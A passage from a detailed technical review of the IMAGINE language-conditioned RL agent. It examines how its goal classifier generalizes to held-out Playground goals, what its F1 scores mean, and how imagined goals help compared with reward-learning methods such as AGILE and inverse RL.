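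Their atoms are the rules that generate each example, but words can also be atoms. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024), which works with annotated kitchen videos, uses verbs and nouns as atoms and keeps their divergence below 0.02. If words are the atoms and each sentence in Playground's printed grammar is counted once, the atom divergence between known and held-out goals is about 0.22, more than ten times the recommended limit.

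"Flower" contributes very little to that figure, which stays at about 0.22 without the eight flower goals. Most of the divergence comes from words that are common in one set and rare in the other. "Grow" opens 49 of the 64 held-out goals but 46 of the 191 known ones, and furniture words appear only once in the held-out set, as "door". A gap between scores on known and held-out goals could therefore partly reflect the larger share of "grow" goals in the held-out set, which may be harder to judge in any combination.

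Compound divergence depends even more on what counts as a compound. If only whole sentences count, it is 1 for any split in which no sentence appears in both sets, even a random one. Keysers and colleagues avoid this by also counting smaller combinations within each example. In Playground, the most informative combination is a predicate with an object or category word, such as "grow" with "tree". The grammar allows 60 such pairs, and each occurs in four sentences, one for "any" and one for each colour. The held-out set contains all four sentences for 15 of the pairs, and these include every held-out goal outside category 1.

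### Random and systematic splits

If the experimenters had instead drawn 64 of the 255 sentences at random, the chance of removing all four sentences for a given pair would have been about 0.4 per cent. On average, only 0.2 of the 60 pairs would have been missing from training. Most test goals would have resembled "grasp red lamp" after training on "grasp blue lamp" and "grasp any lamp". A classifier could have done well on them without applying a predicate to a word it had seen only with another predicate.

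Keysers and colleagues measured how much the choice of split can matter by training three kinds of neural network to turn English questions into database queries, using about 96,000 examples for each split. The networks got 97 to 99 per cent of test questions right with random splits, but only 15 to 19 per cent with splits that maximised compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at 0.02. On SCAN, the same change reduced accuracy from almost 100 per cent to between 1 and 6 per cent. These networks were small by current standards and had no pretraining, but the results show that a good score on a random split is weak evidence of systematic generalization.

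Keysers and colleagues also found that accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Moisio and colleagues dispute that divergence explains the difficulty. They made SCAN's training data more varied, for example by adding invented verbs, and kept the test the same. Accuracy rose, even though the added variety should make the training combinations less like those in the test. A single divergence score would therefore be a poor guide to the difficulty of IMAGINE's split, and which combinations are missing from training matters more.

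Moisio and colleagues also distinguish lexical generalization, where a word appears in a new position, from structural generalization, where a whole phrase structure does. IMAGINE tests only lexical generalization, because every held-out goal follows a sentence pattern that known goals also use, with three words (counting "living thing" as one) in the same order. *Grounding Spatio-Temporal Language with Transformers* (Karch, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2021) later extended this kind of test to descriptions with spatial relations and the past tense.

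### Are these goals "out-of-distribution"?

Colas and colleagues describe all five categories as "out-of-distribution" generalization. One reviewer of their NeurIPS paper objected that the phrase has no clear meaning unless the distribution is specified. Any new sentence is out of distribution relative to the sentences the agent has heard, but "grow green tree" may be quite likely under a good statistical model of those sentences, because it recombines familiar words in a familiar order. The reviewer suggested that the paper was really about generalization.

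The objection is sound. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, also requires the distribution to be defined to suit the application. For most classification tasks, it recommends defining the distribution by labels, so that an out-of-distribution example belongs to a class absent from training. That definition doesn't fit IMAGINE, whose classifier only answers "met" or "not met". For game-playing agents, the survey uses the inputs instead, which fits IMAGINE better because the goal sentence is part of the classifier's input.

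The phrase "out-of-distribution" doesn't specify what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the starting states, the observations, the physics of the environment or the rewards may all differ between training and testing. For held-out goals, Playground keeps the same objects and physics but changes the sentence and the condition for a reward. The partner also arranges the scene to suit the goal, so a test of "grow green tree" always includes a green tree and water, which may seldom have appeared together in training. "A known predicate with a plant name that has never followed it" describes this test much better than "out-of-distribution".

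### Which held-out goals the agent can imagine

The 56 held-out goals that IMAGINE's word-substitution rule can produce are exactly those in categories 1, 3, 4 and 5. The rule's other 80 new sentences are impossible or ungrammatical:

| Imagined sentences | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable held-out goals | grow green tree | 56 |
| Growing furniture or supplies | grow any lamp | 56 |
| Zone names outside the grammar | go left top | 12 |
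| Ungrammatical sentences | grasp red blue thing | 12 |

Four of the twelve zone names, including "go left top", are impossible only because the partner uses the opposite word order. A person would take "left top" to mean the top left corner.

Colas and colleagues probably put the achievable share at 45 per cent rather than 41 because they left out the twelve ungrammatical sentences, which gives 56 out of 124. Their definition does not call for excluding those sentences, and an earlier version of their paper reports 41.2 per cent.

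Because of the overlap, the policy can train on 56 of the 64 held-out goals once imagination begins, so its later scores on those 56 are no longer zero-shot. The classifier still receives no labels for any of the 64, so its predictions for them remain zero-shot.

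## How accurately did the classifier judge the held-out goals?

Colas and colleagues tested the classifier separately before using it to train a policy. They used 50,000 episodes from an agent that had already learned to act to train a modular-attention classifier and, for comparison, a flat classifier on the known goals. The table gives the mean F1 score over ten random seeds, plus or minus one standard deviation. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's initial weights.

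| Classifier | Known goals | Held-out goals |
|---|---|---|
| Modular-attention | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.22 |
| Flat, with a gate | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

The modular classifier judged training goals almost perfectly, even in scenes from episodes outside its training data. It did much worse on held-out goals, but still slightly better than the flat classifier did on training goals.

The flat classifier's 0.22 is weak evidence about systematic generalization, because that classifier had not properly learned the known goals either. The comparison mainly shows that the flat design learns more slowly. According to an earlier version of the paper, the modular classifier converged after 150 rounds of training, while flat classifiers, with and without a gate, had barely converged after 300. This is probably partly because a flat network has 96 inputs for object type, 32 for each of three positions,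 and each input gets about a third as many examples as the matching input in a network that all objects share. A larger flat network with more data might have narrowed the gap, since both designs had hidden layers of only 100 units.

The flat classifier even had an advantage, because it trained on data collected by an agent with a modular classifier. If it had trained alongside a policy, its poor rewards would probably have led to poorer data. Colas and colleagues considered its scores too low to support policy learning and used the modular classifier in all their later experiments.

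### What a score of 0.64 means

Many combinations of precision and recall give an F1 of 0.64, and the comparison does not report the two separately. Suppose that 100 of the test states really meet a goal. Each of these classifiers would score about 0.64 on it:

| Type of error | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types equally | 64 | 36 | 36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
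| Only false negatives | 47 | 0 | 53 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Only false positives | 100 | 113 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

The two classifiers have the same score but would affect a policy very differently. The one with no false positives rewards about half of the successes and none of the failures. The one with no false negatives rewards every success, but more than half of its rewards go to failures. If false positives do more harm, as the evidence from other agents suggests, the first classifier would train a policy much better.

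F1 does fix the ratio of errors to true positives for a single goal:

(FP + FN) / TP = 2 × (1 − F1) / F1

For a goal with an F1 of 0.98, the classifier makes about 4 errors for every 100 true positives. It makes about 113 at an F1 of 0.64 and about 709 at 0.22.

The published score of 0.64 is an average over goals, as Karch and colleagues explain, so most individual goals may score well above or below it. The eight goals that contain the unknown word "flower" lower the average. If they all scored 0, the other 56 held-out goals would average 0.73.

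### Why the spread between runs matters

A modular classifier one standard deviation below the mean would score 0.42 on held-out goals, the score for a goal with nearly three errors per true positive. A classifier one standard deviation above the mean would score 0.86, which corresponds to about one error for every three true positives. Yet scores on known goals hardly differ between runs. The known goals therefore only partly determine a classifier's answers on held-out goals, and the rest depends on chance. An agent cannot tell whether its own classifier is one of the better ones, because all its labels are for known goals.

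With ten seeds, the mean has a standard error of about 0.07, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.80. The modular classifier's lead of 0.42 over the flat one is about six standard errors, so there is little doubt that it did better.

The size of the spread also suggests that the 44 goals in category 5, nearly all of them about growing plants, probably scored well in some runs and badly in others. If the scores on the 64 held-out goals varied independently between runs, most of the variation would cancel out, and the standard deviation of their average could hardly exceed 0.06. The scores must therefore rise and fall together. The 20 goals in categories 1 to 4 are too few to explain the spread, because even if all 20 switched together between 0 and 1, the standard deviation would be only about 0.16. This inference assumes that every goal counts equally in the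 average. Colas and colleagues did not report the spread for each category in this comparison.

They propose, for future work, a method that would use such differences. An agent could train several classifiers and keep only the imagined goals that they all interpret in the same way, since a meaningless goal should produce disagreement. The spread in their results suggests that classifiers trained with different seeds may also disagree about achievable goals such as "grow green tree", in which case the filter would discard some of the goals that make imagination useful.

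### Results by category

Colas and colleagues also tracked each category while the classifier and the policy trained together, with imagination switched off. Their graphs show that after 25,000 episodes, or about 20 retrainings, the classifier generalized well in four of the five categories: new colour-object pairs, "grasp" with "animal", "grasp" with "fly", and "grow" with plants. It failed on the fifth, the unknown word.

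The classifier took time to reach this level of accuracy. In one experiment, the agent began imagining goals after only 6,000 episodes, when it had retrained its classifier about five times, so its first rewards for imagined goals were probably less reliable than later ones.

Karch and colleagues describe their own graph of joint training less favourably, writing that the classifier seems to generalize less well than the policy, especially to new colour-object pairs and to flies. This is surprising for the colour-object pairs, because "grasp red tree" should be one of the easiest held-out goals to judge. However, F1 and success rate measure different things, so a lower number for the classifier does not by itself mean that it generalizes worse. Each of these two categories also contains only four goals, so a problem with a single word can change the result greatly.

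With supervised training, a variant of the classifier did better on the same kinds of goal, scoring 0.94 on eleven goals from categories 1, 3 and 4. This score allows a rough estimate for category 5. If the twelve goals in those three categories averaged 0.94 in the main comparison and the flower goals scored 0, the 44 goals in category 5 must have averaged about 0.67 to produce the overall average of 0.64. That is well above the flat classifier's 0.22, but it means about one error for each true positive. The claim that four categories transferred is a fair summary of the graphs, but in the supervised comparison, transfer from animals to plants was probably only partial on average.

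### Why the classifier failed on "flower"

The word "flower" still has its random starting weights, between −0.1 and 0.1, so it disturbs the LSTM's encoding of the sentence. It is also the last word in all eight goals that contain it, so no later word can correct the encoding before the gate is computed directly from it. In training, every sentence that began "grasp red" ended in a word with trained weights, so the vector for "grasp red flower" may be unlike any that the gate's layer has learned to handle.

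The published scores don't show which errors follow, but two are possible given how the gate works. In a trained classifier, the gate suppresses the type that the sentence names. If "flower" suppresses no type, the classifier treats every object as a mismatch and rejects every state. If the random weights happen to suppress the entry for "cactus", the classifier may accept a red cactus in the hand. F1 would be close to zero in both cases, but only the second would teach a policy to do the wrong thing. IMAGINE avoids this harm because it cannot imagine goals with a word that the partner never uses.

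The classifier would score poorly if it ignored the unknown word "flower" and relied on "red". It would treat "Grasp red flower" as "grasp any red thing", accepting every red flower in the hand but also red objects of the 31 other types. If the test data contained each type equally often, its precision would be 1/32 and its F1 about 0.06. For "grow red flower", which involves only the 20 living types, F1 would still be about 0.10.

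"Grasp any flower" doesn't give a colour, so the classifier could identify a flower only by elimination, as Colas and colleagues point out. The known goals name each of the other 31 types, but the classifier judges one sentence and one scene at a time and has no list of the types already named.

Even a few descriptions containing "flower" would start to adjust its weights. Word representations pretrained on ordinary text could also supply some of the meaning, but Colas and colleagues excluded pretrained language models to study agents with no prior knowledge of language.

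### Why "grow" can transfer to plants

The classifier only has to detect a change in size, which appears in the same feature for a tree as for a lion. A gate that learns to let this feature through for "grow red lion" can also let it through for "grow green tree".

This works because all objects have the same list of features. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that they built this assumption into their model, reasoning that systematic generalization can occur when objects share attributes. Playground also makes growth unusually simple to represent. If growth changed a plant's height but an animal's weight, training on growing animals would not teach a classifier to let the height feature through.

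The known goal "grow any red thing" also provides some positive examples of growing plants. In the same states, "grow red animal" is a negative example unless an animal has grown too, so the classifier can learn that plants can grow and that they don't count as animals.

The classifier could also learn something false from the same examples. Whenever a known "grow" goal names a type or category, it refers to animals, so a growing plant is always a negative example for these goals. Because the LSTM processes the sentence as a whole, it could learn to accept plants after "grow" only if the sentence ends in "thing", a rule that works perfectly on known goals. A classifier that followed this rule would reject "grow green tree" even if it judged "grasp green tree" correctly. Another network could learn to treat "tree" the same way after either verb and transfer successfully.

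Both rules fit the training labels, which could explain why classifiers that agree on known goals differ so much on held-out ones. Colas and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one could test it by comparing the gates for "grow green tree" in high-scoring and low-scoring runs. If it is right, the unsuccessful classifiers should let the change in size through but fail to suppress the entry for "tree".

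### Do the tests match the classifier's job?

IMAGINE trains its classifier only on the final state of each episode, but hindsight replay uses it to compute rewards for states throughout an episode. Colas and colleagues reproduced this difference in the supervised comparison by training on final states and testing on states from any point in other episodes, which makes the test more realistic. The classifier still scored 0.98 on known goals, so the change in states causes little trouble by itself. Most of the drop to 0.64 must come from the new sentences, or from their combination with unfamiliar states.

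The proportion of positive examples also affects the F1 score. Few goals are met at the start of an episode, when the hand is in the centre and nothing has grown, so states from throughout an episode probably include a smaller proportion of successes than final states do. A classifier that accepts 90 per cent of successes and 1 per cent of failures has an F1 of about 0.90 if 10 per cent of the test states meet the goal, but about 0.62 if only 1 per cent do. The score drops because there are more failures for each success, so false positives make up a larger share of the states the classifier accepts.

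This complicates the comparison between known and held-out goals. If the agent that collected the data grew plants less often than it achieved known goals, category 5 scores would be lower even at the same error rates. The comparison doesn't include success counts for held-out goals, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from a difference in success rates.

For joint training, Colas and colleagues tested the classifier on a fixed dataset that a separate policy had collected. Using the same data for every run makes the runs easier to compare. But in joint training each classifier judges the states that its own policy visits, and they warn that the scores may not accurately describe how well it generalizes there.

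The fixed dataset can miss errors that are common in the agent's own data. For example, if a classifier mistakes grasping a green tree for growing it, the agent's policy may learn to grasp trees. A separate policy that waters them would seldom produce a state that exposes the error. The fixed dataset can also make a classifier look worse than it is in use if it contains situations the agent's own policy never reaches.

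The supervised scores also come from a classifier that had good data from the start. An IMAGINE agent's first episodes are probably closer to the random-action episodes, which had too few positive examples for some goals. The scores of 0.98 and 0.64 are therefore better estimates of what the classifier can learn late in training than of its early performance.

### What the comparison left out

The flat classifier is a weak baseline for testing the architecture, because almost any design that shares weights across objects would probably beat it. Karch and colleagues mention two earlier designs that work with objects or pairs of objects, relation networks and a transformer layer, but they compare their classifier only with flat ones. The results therefore support treating objects separately, but they don't show that combining a gate with an OR is better than the alternatives.

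All the scores also depend on features that engineers supplied. The environment gives the classifier each object's exact type and size. It also tracks which object is which, so it can calculate each change since the start of the episode. One reviewer of the paper by Colas and colleagues proposed using environments such as Doom, where an agent must learn its own representation from images. Karch and colleagues suggest combining their design with algorithms that learn to separate a scene into objects without labels, but they did not try it.

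Learned features could weaken transfer. If a feature mixed size with type, it would be harder for one gate to detect growth in both lions and trees. The system would also have to match each object in the current image to the same object at the start of the episode, because matching a large tree to a different, smaller one would look like growth.

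## Does the classifier's judgement help the agent learn imagined goals?

When an IMAGINE agent first receives the goal "grow green tree", it already tends to bring the tree food or water, because it has learned to grow animals that way. Colas and colleagues tested agents on plant goals before imagination began and found that the agents brought food and water about equally often. Plants grow only with water, so about half of these attempts fail.

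Practice on imagined goals changes this. Once imagination is on, the agent sets itself the goal "grow green tree". Carrying food to the tree doesn't make it grow, so the classifier outputs "no" and the policy gets no reward. When the agent carries water instead, the tree grows, the classifier detects the change in size and the policy gets a reward. Over many attempts, the policy learns to bring water more often. Colas and colleagues use the term "behavioural adaptation" for this kind of improvement, in which the policy trains on the classifier's own rewards for an imagined goal.

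The agent learns that plants need water by trying both supplies, and the classifier identifies which attempts worked. The classifier has no information about what plants need.

Colas and colleagues describe the policy's adaptation as working against its generalization from animals. The adaptation is slow, probably because one network serves all goals. Food still earns rewards for "grow red lion", so the same weights must favour water for a tree while still allowing food for a lion.

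Colas and colleagues say the success rate on plant goals can't exceed 0.5 without such practice, which assumes that the scene contains both food and water. But they describe the partner as adding only water when the goal names a plant, so food could appear only as the one remaining random object. In most of these scenes, a policy that brought the plant whichever supply it found would succeed. The even split between food and water suggests that the test scenes contained both, which doesn't match that description.

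### How much imagination adds

The table gives success rates on held-out goals at the end of training, averaged over ten seeds, plus or minus one standard deviation. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if imagination had no effect.

| Policy | Without imagination | With imagination | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular-attention | 0.51 ± 0.1 | 0.76 ± 0.1 | 0.00005 |
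| Flat | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 0.15 ± 0.05 | 0.66 |

A simple illustration shows why 0.51 is about what one should expect without imagination. Suppose the policy always succeeds on the 12 goals in categories 1, 3 and 4, succeeds half the time on the 44 goals in category 5, and never succeeds on the 8 flower goals:

(12 × 1 + 44 × 0.5 + 8 × 0) / 64 = 34/64 ≈ 0.53

Real success rates are less tidy, but Colas and colleagues' graphs show the same pattern. For the agents that imagined goals, the same calculation can be reversed to estimate the success rate in category 5. A rate of 0.76 over 64 goals is equivalent to achieving about 48.6 goals every time. If 12 of those come from categories 1, 3 and 4 and none from the flower goals, the average for category 5 must be about 0.83. Imagination therefore seems to help mainly with growing plants, where the policy had the most room to improve.

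The flat policy gained nothing, although its rewards came from a classifier of the same modular design. It succeeded on only 40 per cent of known goals, against 95 per cent for the modular policy, so it could not learn well even where the classifier's rewards were almost always right.

A classifier with an average F1 of only 0.64 on held-out goals could raise the policy's success rate to 0.76 because the policy can learn from imperfect rewards, as long as water earns more than food. Suppose the classifier accepts half of the plants that have grown and 2 per cent of those that haven't. Out of 100 attempts with each supply, water would earn 50 rewards and food 2. The policy would still learn to use water, though more slowly than with a perfect classifier. A classifier that accepted any plant touched by a supply would be far more harmful, because food and water would then earn the same.

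Imagining goals helped the agents whether they began after 6,000 episodes or after 48,000, halfway through training. To compare how agents explored, Colas and colleagues counted how often an agent did something that an onlooker might take for purposeful, whether or not it was the agent's goal at the time. Agents that imagined goals did things that met held-out goals more often than other agents did, and they also carried food or water to furniture more often. They did things that met known goals about as often as other agents.

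### Which imagined goals help

To find out what makes imagination useful, Colas and colleagues replaced the word-substitution rule with several alternatives.

| Variant | What the agent imagines | Success on held-out goals, compared with no imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 56 of the 64 held-out goals and 80 impossible or ungrammatical sentences | higher |
| Oracle | all 64 held-out goals and nothing else | higher, about equal to the standard rule |
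| Lower coverage | a random half of what the standard rule produces | higher |
| Lower precision | everything from the standard rule, plus a random string of words for each sentence outside the held-out set | no significant difference |
| Random | only random strings of words | no significant difference |

The random variant rules out the possibility that extra goals help simply by adding noise, which can stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. Another control replaced the sentences with random vectors and also had no significant effect.

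In each run of the lower-coverage variant, the agent practised some plant goals and never imagined others. Its success rates on the two groups did not differ significantly, and both were higher than without imagination. Practising growing green trees apparently also makes the agent better at growing blue bushes. So even if the classifier rejected "grow green tree" in every state, the policy could still learn to water trees from rewards for other plants.

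The oracle also imagines the eight flower goals, which the standard rule cannot produce. If the agent had mastered them, the oracle's success rate would have risen by 8/64, or 0.125, but it was about the same as the standard rule's. That fits the classifier's failure on the word "flower", since imagining a goal doesn't help if the classifier cannot recognise when the agent has achieved it.

The result for lower precision is harder to explain. Adding 80 random strings lowers the achievable share of imagined goals from 41 per cent to about 26. Because the agent spends half its episodes on imagined goals, the share of all episodes spent on achievable imagined goals falls from 21 per cent to about 13. This loss of practice could explain the weaker result, but the oracle practises achievable goals far more than the standard rule does and gains nothing from it. Alternatively, the classifier may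 reward pointless behaviour by accepting some nonsense sentences in arbitrary states. That should have made the random variant worse than no imagination, but it wasn't significantly worse. With ten seeds, a smaller benefit may also have gone undetected.

All these variants change the goals but keep the classifier. None replaces the classifier's rewards with correct ones, so they don't show how much its mistakes reduce the agent's success.

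In another experiment, Colas and colleagues had the partner describe outcomes only during the first tenth of training. After that, the classifier received no new labels and had to supply rewards based on the earlier ones. Agents that imagined goals still did significantly better on held-out goals than agents that had a partner throughout but imagined nothing. When the partner was instead present in a random tenth of all episodes, the imagining agents only matched the agents that imagined nothing and had a partner throughout. Early descriptions are more useful, probably because the classifier becomes reliable sooner. These comparisons used five seeds each.

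### Nobody corrects the classifier on imagined goals

Imagined goals enter the policy's training but never the classifier's, so no label ever corrects the classifier's mistakes on them.

AGILE, the earlier system that learned from expert examples, deals with this problem differently. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained its reward model on pairs of an instruction and a state. An expert dataset supplies the positive pairs. The negative ones are states that the policy itself reached while trying to follow the instruction. The policy receives a reward of 1 whenever the model's probability exceeds 0.5:

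r = 1 if D(c, s) > 0.5, otherwise 0

where c is the instruction, s the state and D the reward model. If the policy discovers a state that the model wrongly accepts, that state can enter the next training batch as a negative example.

As the policy improves, more of its states are real successes, which the method trains the model to reject. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the policy's states by the model's score and discard the top part as probable successes. They got the best results by discarding 75 per cent. When they discarded less, the agent learned faster at first but got worse after 100 to 200 million steps. Discarding too much also weakens training, because it removes some of the false positives that are most useful for correcting the model.

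Early in training, AGILE's reward model had a false-positive rate between 20 and 50 per cent, depending on how many states Bahdanau and colleagues discarded. The agent still learned faster than one trained with the same algorithm on correct rewards. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the early false positives served as a curriculum, with rewards that were easy to get at first and stricter later. This result seems to conflict with the evidence that false positives slow learning. The difference may be that AGILE's model kept training on the policy's own states and reached an accuracy of 99.5 per cent. IMAGINE has no comparable way to make its rewards for an imagined goal stricter.

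AGILE's method would not work unchanged for imagined goals, because they have no expert examples to serve as positives. If all the policy's attempts at "grow green tree" became negative examples, the classifier would learn to reject every attempt at that goal.

Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, tried another remedy. Their agents follow written directions through photographed buildings and succeed if they stop within three metres of the right place. A second network generates new directions to match a route the agent has taken. These can serve as extra goals for the policy, extra positive examples for the reward model, or both.

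| Policy practises generated goals | Reward model trains on generated goals | Success rate in familiar buildings |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.449 |
| yes | no | 0.399 |
| no | yes | 0.427 |
| yes | yes | 0.503 |

Training the policy on generated goals made it worse unless the reward model was also trained on them. Zhou and Small explain that the reward model could not otherwise judge these goals well. Training only the reward model on them also hurt, because the generated directions then appeared only in positive examples. The reward model learned to recognise the directions themselves and gave high rewards whatever the agent did.

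The finding does not apply everywhere, since IMAGINE's policy benefits from imagined goals that its classifier has never trained on. The directions in this experiment average 29 words and come from many writers, whereas an imagined sentence in Playground recombines a few familiar words in a familiar order. With more varied language, it is less safe to assume that a reward model can judge goals it never trained on.

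### Is it easier to learn what to achieve than how to achieve it?

One reviewer of the NeurIPS paper by Colas and colleagues suggested that imagination helps because a reward model that generalizes is easier to learn than a policy that generalizes. The policy can then benefit from the reward model's better generalization by training on new goals. Bahdanau and colleagues had the same intuition about AGILE, expecting knowledge of what an instruction requires to transfer better than knowledge of how to carry it out.

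The researchers tested this in a five-by-five grid, where an agent moves coloured shapes to satisfy instructions such as placing a red circle directly above a blue square. After training, they made all red squares immovable. Most instructions involving red squares remained possible, since the agent could move the other object, but many of its habits no longer worked. Its success rate on these instructions fell from 98 to 52 per cent. They then froze the reward model and trained the policy on its rewards in the changed world, which raised the success rate to 69.3 per cent.

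The frozen model was still useful, but the policy recovered only 17 of the 46 points it had lost. Bahdanau and colleagues did not report the same retraining with correct rewards, so the rest of the gap could come from either the reward model or the policy. The test's design also favours the reward model, because only the way to reach the goal changes, not the condition for success. A red circle above a blue square looks the same whether or not red squares can move. The instructions were all familiar, so this tests transfer to a new environment rather than to new goals.

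Bahdanau and colleagues tested new goals separately, by holding out a random 10 per cent of their 990 instructions. The agent did as well on these as on the others. Because the split was random, this is weaker evidence than IMAGINE's held-out goals. Some instructions have exact equivalents. For example, the agent being east of a square is the same as the square being west of the agent. The networks were also laid out to follow the grammar of each instruction. And since the test measured the policy's success, we cannot tell from it whether the reward model generalizes better than the policy.

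A second AGILE task gives some indirect support. The agent had to arrange four blocks into shapes such as a line or a circle, and people judged the results. It succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes when only those four blocks were present, but in 24 per cent when four blocks of another colour were in the way. When it failed, it tended to build towards the correct shape and then get stuck, which suggests it had more trouble carrying out the instruction than understanding it.

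### Rewards and policies in new houses

The most direct comparison comes from *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019), which uses the example of the command "go to the fruit bowl". A reward function for this command only needs to recognise a fruit bowl, so it can work in any house, while a policy needs to follow a different route in each house.

They built 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts, with commands to go somewhere or to move an object from one place to another. For each training task, the system received ten demonstrations and had to infer a reward function that would explain them, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. The reward function r has adjustable weights θ, and each update changes them in the direction

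Σ (ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ*(s, a)) ∇r(s, a)

Here ρ_demo is how often the demonstrations take action a in state s, and ρ* is how often the best policy for the current reward function would do so. ∇r is the change in the weights that would raise the reward for that state and action. The update therefore raises the reward for actions the demonstrators take more often than that policy does, and lowers it for actions they take less often. Computing ρ* exactly requires a full map of each training house, but the trained reward function needs only the command, the agent's view and its action. It outputs a number rather than a yes or no.

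Fu and colleagues compared these rewards with a policy trained to copy the best action in every training situation. They also trained a reward function directly on the correct rewards, to show what a better one could achieve. To turn a reward function into behaviour, they either computed the best policy exactly from a map or trained an agent by trial and error with DQN, a standard algorithm. The table gives success rates in per cent.

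| Method | Training tasks | New tasks in familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Reward from demonstrations, exact planning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward from correct values, exact planning | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| Reward from demonstrations, trial and error | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Reward from correct values, trial and error | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

With exact planning, the reward functions transferred far better than the copied policy. In new houses, the reward learned from demonstrations kept more than half of its training-task success, while the policy kept about a fifth. However, the comparison gives the reward function a large advantage, because the planner works out a new solution for each house from a complete map, while the policy has to act immediately. The copied policy had also failed on most of its training tasks.

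The advantage disappeared without a map. An agent that learned by trial and error from the transferred reward succeeded in about 8 per cent of tasks, no better than the copied policy in new houses. The main obstacle was exploration, because an agent that almost never reaches the goal by chance gets too little reward to learn from, however accurate the reward is. Even with a reward trained on correct values, the agent succeeded in only 9.2 per cent of tasks.

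Fu and colleagues then added hints, computed from the map, that steered the agent towards the goal. In new houses, the reward trained on correct values rose to 57.5 per cent, but the one learned from demonstrations reached only 14.9 per cent. They suggest that small, spurious variations in the reward learned from demonstrations misled the learner, although a planner could ignore them. That reward was also often given when the agent carried an object to the right place without putting it down, so a policy trained on it could learn to stop one step too early.

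Growing plants poses less of an exploration problem for IMAGINE's policy. The policy already carries supplies to plants and picks the right supply about half the time, so it earns rewards from the start. If it had never learned to grow animals, even an accurate classifier might have had very few successes to reward.

### Evidence against the claim

Learning a reward function from behaviour is also limited by ambiguity, since different rewards can fit the same demonstrations. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how people act, this ambiguity is too great to guarantee the right behaviour once the environment changes, even slightly. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which a copied policy behaves almost meaninglessly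 in a new environment. Planning in that environment with an arbitrary reward that fits the demonstrations also produces behaviour with little resemblance to the demonstrator's. IMAGINE avoids this ambiguity for known goals because the partner labels outcomes directly, but those labels can still fit several rules for held-out goals.

A learned reward can produce a worse policy than plain imitation. Zhou and Small adapted two earlier reward-learning methods to their buildings and compared them, on human-written directions, with a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations. The imitation policy succeeded on 44.5 per cent of new directions in familiar buildings and 30.0 per cent in unfamiliar ones. The method based on Fu and colleagues' work succeeded on 35.9 and 21.6 per cent, and AGILE on 23.1 and 25.3 per cent. However, the agents could not retrain in the unfamiliar buildings, and a transferable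 reward should help most when agents can retrain.

A reward model can also fail because a new scene looks different. *RoboScape-R* (2025) reports robot experiments in which a learned reward model gave meaningless rewards in a scene it had not trained on, so it failed to recognise success. A hand-written reward rule still worked in that scene, but the policy trained with it sometimes failed to lower the arm or place the object. Playground largely removes the problem of recognising success in new scenes, because its features describe every object in the same exact terms.

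In graphs by Karch and colleagues, the classifier appeared to generalize less well than the policy to new colour-object pairs and to flies, which seems to contradict the claim even within Playground. The agents in that experiment imagined no goals, so the classifier's rewards for those sentences did not contribute to the policy's success. But the two scores use different measures and different data, so the result casts doubt on the claim without settling whether the classifier or the policy transfers better.

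It makes sense that the policy needs little help with these goals. Grasping a red tree takes the same movements as grasping a green one, and grasping a fly is much like grasping a lion. Growing a tree is different, because half of what worked for lions no longer works. The immovable squares and the new houses also changed how to succeed, but success still looked much the same. A reward model has a good chance of transferring better than the policy in cases like these, but there is little evidence that it does when only the wording changes and the means stay the same.

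A fairer comparison would score the policy and the classifier on the same episodes. The policy would attempt each held-out goal, the classifier would judge the states the policy reached, and a ground-truth check would score both. Running this comparison before imagination begins and again afterwards would also show whether the policy had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

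## Does transfer survive when goals mention relations between objects or past events?

IMAGINE's classifier processes one object at a time, so it can recognize "grasp red tree" but not "grasp something to the right of a dog". To handle relational goals, Karch and colleagues gave the shared network each unordered pair of objects, along with the features of the agent's body. An OR again combines the outputs, so the classifier accepts a scene if any pair meets the goal.

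This test reuses the 50,000 recorded episodes from the supervised comparison, relabelled with goals about grasping. The new two-object goals, such as "grasp any right_of dog thing", use four relations: left of, right of, above and below. The relation depends on where the grasped object was at the start of the episode, before the agent moved it. The classifier can work this out because its input includes the object's current position and the change since the start.

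| F1 score | One-object goals | Two-object goals |
|---|---|---|
| Known goals | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Held-out goals | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |

The classifier did better on held-out goals than on known ones, which is odd. Karch and colleagues explain that they held out only two two-object goals, "grasp any left_of blue thing" and "grasp any right_of dog thing". These are about 1 per cent of the 160 goals that the sentence pattern allows, and both use a relation that appeared in training with many other reference objects. The score of 0.97 is therefore decent evidence that the pair design can represent relations, but weak evidence about transfer.

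The 0.94 score mentioned earlier covers eleven of the easier held-out goals. It excludes "flower" and growing plants, so it isn't comparable with the 0.64 from the main comparison.

The classifier can't judge some goals. Adding an object still can't change an OR from "yes" to "no", so the classifier can't tell whether the agent is holding the rightmost object in the scene. It also misses most past events because it receives only the current state and the net change since the start. An object that the agent picked up and put back therefore looks untouched.

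### Judging a whole episode

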